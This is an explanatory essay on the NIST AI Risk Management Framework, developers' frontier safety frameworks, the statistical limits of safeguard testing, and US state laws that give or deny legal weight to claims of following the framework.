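More testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 independent attempts to get weapons instructions out of a model, and every attempt fails. If the safeguards' true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.0003, so at 95% confidence the test cannot rule out a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if users make a million such requests a month, about 300 could succeed.

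The calculation also overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that attempts are independent and that real attackers behave like the testers. But an attacker who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards can reuse it and share it.

Aviation regulators set a far stricter limit, expecting a failure condition that could bring down an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Proving such a rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts and from designs in which one part can fail without the others. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a language model.

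Frontier model developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of numerical limits on risk. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers can test for an ability today without estimating how often someone will abuse it. However, the threshold does not specify how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. A promise of "strong safeguards above this level" therefore can't be compared with other dangers in the way an airline passenger can compare a risk of one in a billion.

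### Developers' own frameworks

After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks. These policies set out how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks, usually based on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

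| Dimension | Median score | Score if one company adopted every best practice found among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

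These scores need careful reading because they reflect what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on its quality. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Still, the figures in the right-hand column are hard to dismiss, because they count only commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

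The AI RMF's strongest parts address weaknesses in these policies. Govern calls for named responsibilities, Map 1.5 for a documented risk tolerance, and Measure 1.3 for assessors from outside the development team, whereas seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The company frameworks name particular dangerous abilities and tie safeguards to them, which the AI RMF does not do. A developer would benefit from using both, although neither provides a defensible number for risk tolerance.

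### A hypothetical case: a model that can break into networks

Suppose a developer rates a new model at the top of its own scale for cyber capability. In a test with the safeguards off and nobody defending, the model breaks into a well-protected simulated company network every time, without human help. The developer has to decide whether to release it.

Under Measure 2.3, the developer would need results from conditions similar to deployment. Its test is a good way to find out what the model can do, but gives little idea of what a criminal could do with the safeguards on and a security team watching. The developer would therefore have to test the safeguards separately, and even if every test attack failed, a later one could still succeed. If the model is cheap to run, an attacker who gets past the safeguards once can afford to attack many networks.

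Under Map 5.1, the developer would estimate the harm to the people who depend on those networks, many of whom are not its customers. Under Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6, it would write down a tolerance for that harm and compare the residual risk with it. Manage 1.4 would be less useful because it covers documenting the residual risk to users and to organisations that acquire the system, and a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into may be neither.

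NIST defines risk by likelihood as well as magnitude, so good safeguards can make even a very dangerous ability tolerable. On this reading, a developer could deploy a model able to break into a well-protected network unaided and still follow the framework, provided that it judged the remaining risk acceptable. One could also argue that such a model is already a catastrophic risk, and that the instruction to stop applies until the developer shows that the safeguards hold, but this fits the text less well. The AI RMF would leave outsiders with a better record to examine, if the developer chose to publish it, but it would not settle whether to deploy the model.

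### NIST's separate guidance for frontier models

NIST has also been writing more specialised documents, including *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), whose second public draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025 (NIST, *Guidelines*, 2024). The AI RMF is meant for any organisation and any harm, and starts from a system's purpose. AI 800-1 is meant for developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, and addresses their deliberate use to cause harm. This makes it a better starting point than the AI RMF for risks from weapons and hacking, but not for accidents or loss of control.

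Other drafts deal with measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, which covers how to run automated tests of language models so that the results are valid and reproducible. The newest draft, SP 2400-801, covers uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced it on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

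None of the AI RMF's subcategories includes measuring uplift. In a hypothetical trial, 40 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help and 40 others attempt it with only a search engine. If 12 of the first group and 8 of the second succeed, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger trial would give a developer real evidence for the likelihood estimate in Map 5.1. The developer would still have to guess how many people want to build a weapon and how many of those who completed the laboratory task could complete the remaining steps.

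## What a claim to follow the framework is worth

An organisation can truthfully say that it follows the AI RMF after doing very little of the work. The framework is voluntary, no regulator enforces it, and NIST does not certify organisations that use it. Users also choose which subcategories to apply. A company that has written down the purpose of one chatbot can therefore make the same claim as a company that has worked through all 72 subcategories for every system it runs.

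Outside auditors issue certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certificate means an auditor checked how the company organises its AI work. It does not show that the company follows the AI RMF, or that any particular system is safe.

### What an outsider should ask to see

Suppose an employer is choosing health cover for its staff, and the insurer with the chatbot says it follows the framework. The employer could ask for five things.

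| Ask for | What it should contain | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Current and target profiles | The subcategories the insurer achieves now, those it is working towards, and its reasons for leaving any out | The two profiles are identical |
| Dated risk tolerances | The limit of 20 serious errors a month, who approved it and every later change | Only the latest version survives |
| Test records | The 5,000 conversations, the nine errors, the range around the estimate and the names of the judges | A pass mark with no counts |
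| Statement of residual risk | The errors that still reach customers, and the harms that nobody measured | "No significant risk remains" |
| A decision against deployment | A system that executives stopped, restricted or retired, and the evidence they had | Every proposal went ahead as planned |

The last item is the hardest to fake, but it is also the easiest to misread. If a sound review stops one proposal in 20, a company with two AI systems has a 90% chance of never having stopped one, so an empty record is little evidence of a poor review. For a company with 60 systems, the chance is about 5%, and the employer should wonder whether the review ever stops anything.

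The insurer may have good reason to withhold some test records, because a list of questions that fool the chatbot would help people who want to misuse it. The insurer could still let an independent auditor read those records in confidence.

An example with invented figures shows how much the documents matter. Suppose 30% of insurers manage AI risk well, and 90% of those claim to follow the framework. Suppose 60% of the rest also make the claim, because it takes no effort. An insurer that makes the claim then has a 39% chance of managing AI risk well, only slightly above the employer's starting estimate of 30%. If 70% of the insurers that manage it well can produce all five items, but only 10% of the others can, an insurer that produces them has a 75% chance of managing it well.

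### Where the law gives a claim force

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Privacy Shield had a public list of members, so anyone could check a company's claim. A claim to follow the AI RMF is much harder to prove false, because a company can point to whichever subcategories it did carry out.

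Some states have tried to reward use of the framework with a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named practice. Colorado's act of May 2024 covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using such systems could demonstrate this care with a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, but the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists seven further steps, including an impact assessment, a yearly review and a chance for consumers to appeal. A company that took all the steps would have gained a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court would have assumed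 reasonable care until someone disproved it.

The act also contained an affirmative defence, which lets a company escape liability even though it broke the law. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required the company to prove that it had found and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. The company also had to comply with both the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. In place of those two, it could use another recognised framework about as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

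If an employer's hiring software had marked down older applicants, the attorney general could have sued even after an internal review found the fault and the employer fixed it. The employer could have produced the review, the fix and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It is much less clear how it would have proved compliance with the NIST framework, which lets users choose among its outcomes. The act let the attorney general make rules about the defence, and those rules would probably have had to name the subcategories that counted. The defence would have worked only against the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still have sued under other discrimination law.

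No company ever used the defence. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 act's duties were due to start, and Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the act "will not take effect". The new law's duties, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), begin on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them. Legislators removed the duty of care and the requirement for risk management programmes, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

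The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), sets specific duties instead. A company must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them, explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome, and keep records for three years. People can also ask for human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. An outsider can check whether a company has met most of these duties without knowing anything about risk management.

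The sections on companies' duties do not mention NIST, and the official summary lists no defence for following a framework. Until 2030 the attorney general must give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing, if a cure seems possible, whether or not the company uses the AI RMF. The insurer's chatbot would probably fall outside the law, which excludes tools that only answer consumers' questions, provided that nobody intends them for decisions about coverage and a usage policy forbids that use.

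Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, does have a safe harbour that mentions NIST. As enacted, it protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile has no actions for the subcategory on risk tolerance, so a company might argue that it substantially complied without a written limit on risk.

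California's SB 53, also passed in 2025, instead requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer does not have to adopt the AI RMF, but it must comply with what it publishes, and the state can seek penalties if it does not. If a developer promised in this document to have independent assessors test every model, as Measure 1.3 suggests, it would turn a voluntary outcome into an obligation, while a vaguer promise to "draw on" the AI RMF would commit it to very little.

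The federal government has added a second voluntary scheme. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it to the public. Until it is released, outsiders cannot check a claim to follow it.

### Does voluntary guidance work?

Speed is one argument for it. NIST produced the AI RMF in 18 months with contributions from more than 240 organisations, and companies have been able to use it since January 2023. Colorado's first act was law for two years without any of its main duties taking effect. Still, legislators can act quickly when they agree, and the act's replacement went from introduction to signature in 13 days.

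A voluntary framework can also serve many sectors at once. The strongest argument for the AI RMF is probably that it helps organisations that already want to manage AI risk but do not know where to start, because this benefit does not depend on outside pressure.

Supporters also point to wide uptake, which is harder to establish. The 240 organisations helped to write the framework but may not use it. NIST's website links to examples of organisations that do, but these cannot show what share of companies have adopted the framework, or how much of it they follow.

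The main objection is that careful companies gain too little from following the framework. They pay for large tests and independent assessors, while a careless competitor makes the same claim for free. In the employer's calculation above, the claim alone raised the employer's confidence by only nine percentage points, which is unlikely to win a careful insurer much business. Buyers could change this by asking for the documents, but a small buyer may lack both the bargaining power to get them and the staff to read them.

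Legal rewards strengthen the incentive, but they may lead a company to write the documents and change nothing else. A company that wants a safe harbour needs documents that will persuade an attorney general, and writing them costs less than improving its chatbot. Colorado's 2024 defence had some protection against this, since a company also had to find and cure the actual violation.

Evidence on whether the framework reduces harm would settle much of the argument. In section 4 of the framework, *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluation to future work with the AI community, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It encouraged users to evaluate their own results in the meantime and listed nine benefits they should expect, such as better documentation, clearer go/no-go decisions and more capacity for testing. All nine concern what happens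 inside organisations or between them and others, and none is a fall in the number of people harmed.

NIST's later plans give little sign of such an evaluation. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described tests of AI models, research on the effects of AI systems and a revision of the framework, but no study of whether the framework works.

A study of whether the framework reduces incidents would be hard to do well. Careful companies are more likely to adopt the framework, so adopters might have fewer incidents than other companies even if the framework did nothing. Adopters may also monitor their systems more closely and so report more incidents, which would make the framework look harmful. A fairer test would assign AI systems at random to the full process or to a company's usual practice, and have the same outside team look for incidents in both groups.

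The test would need to be large. Suppose 10% of systems cause a serious incident in a year and the full process cuts that to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies run that many comparable systems, so several would have to take part. The method fails for catastrophic risks because the events are too rare to count.

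### Which version a company means

NIST is revising the framework but had published no new version by early December 2026. Its main page still offers version 1.0. The March slides list "Revised NIST AI RMF" under future work. NIST updated the page for its wider programme on 30 September and mentions no new version there.

Some vendors nevertheless write about a version 1.1. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) uses the number in its title but acknowledges that NIST has not published such a document. The number is a reasonable guess, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and the second for minor ones, and plans a formal review with outside input by 2028. But no such version exists today, so a buyer should ask any company that claims to comply with it what it actually used.

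How much the revision changes depends on how broadly NIST reads the White House's instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion:

- **Govern 3** is the clearest target, because it gives priority to workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST could reword the category's heading and Govern 3.1, on diverse teams. If it deleted the whole category, it would also lose Govern 3.2, which covers responsibility for human oversight of AI systems and has nothing to do with the instruction.
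- **Measure 2.12** covers the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing AI models. It does not mention climate change by name, so on a literal reading it could stay.
- **The introductory chapters** contain similar language. NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams", and the NIST executive summary describes responsible AI as equitable and links it to sustainability.

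Misinformation is mainly a subject of the Generative AI Profile, a separate document that the instruction does not name.

If NIST deleted a passage, the insurer could still test whether its chatbot gives worse answers to customers who write in imperfect English, and discrimination law would still apply to its decisions. But safe harbours tied to the "latest" or "most recent" version change whenever NIST revises the document. If NIST removed an outcome from a document named in such a law, a company could stop working toward that outcome and keep its legal protection, even though no state legislator had voted on the change.

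NIST is also planning a profile for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April, proposes guidance for operators whose AI systems may control physical equipment. The guidance would cover predictable behaviour, resistance to attack, and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. Operators could then pass these requirements on to their suppliers in usable form.

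This could make a claim to follow the framework more informative. A water company buying AI software to adjust its pumps could require the supplier to provide a test result showing that the pumps return to a safe setting when a sensor fails. But the profile is still only a two-page outline with a request for ideas, so no supplier can yet claim to follow it.

The name of the framework may change as well. President Trump's order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and non-statutory documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order left the legal definition of AI alone and that agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on the term.

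NIST has already changed some names. In November it issued a draft on attacks against AI systems as an "SI Report" (NIST (2026)), and its topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST (2017)), although the page's menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". If the revised framework appears under a new title, a company relying on Texas's safe harbour may have to argue about whether the renamed document is the "most recent version" of the old one. Buyers can avoid this problem in their own contracts by citing the framework's document number and version, currently NIST AI 100-1, version 1.0.
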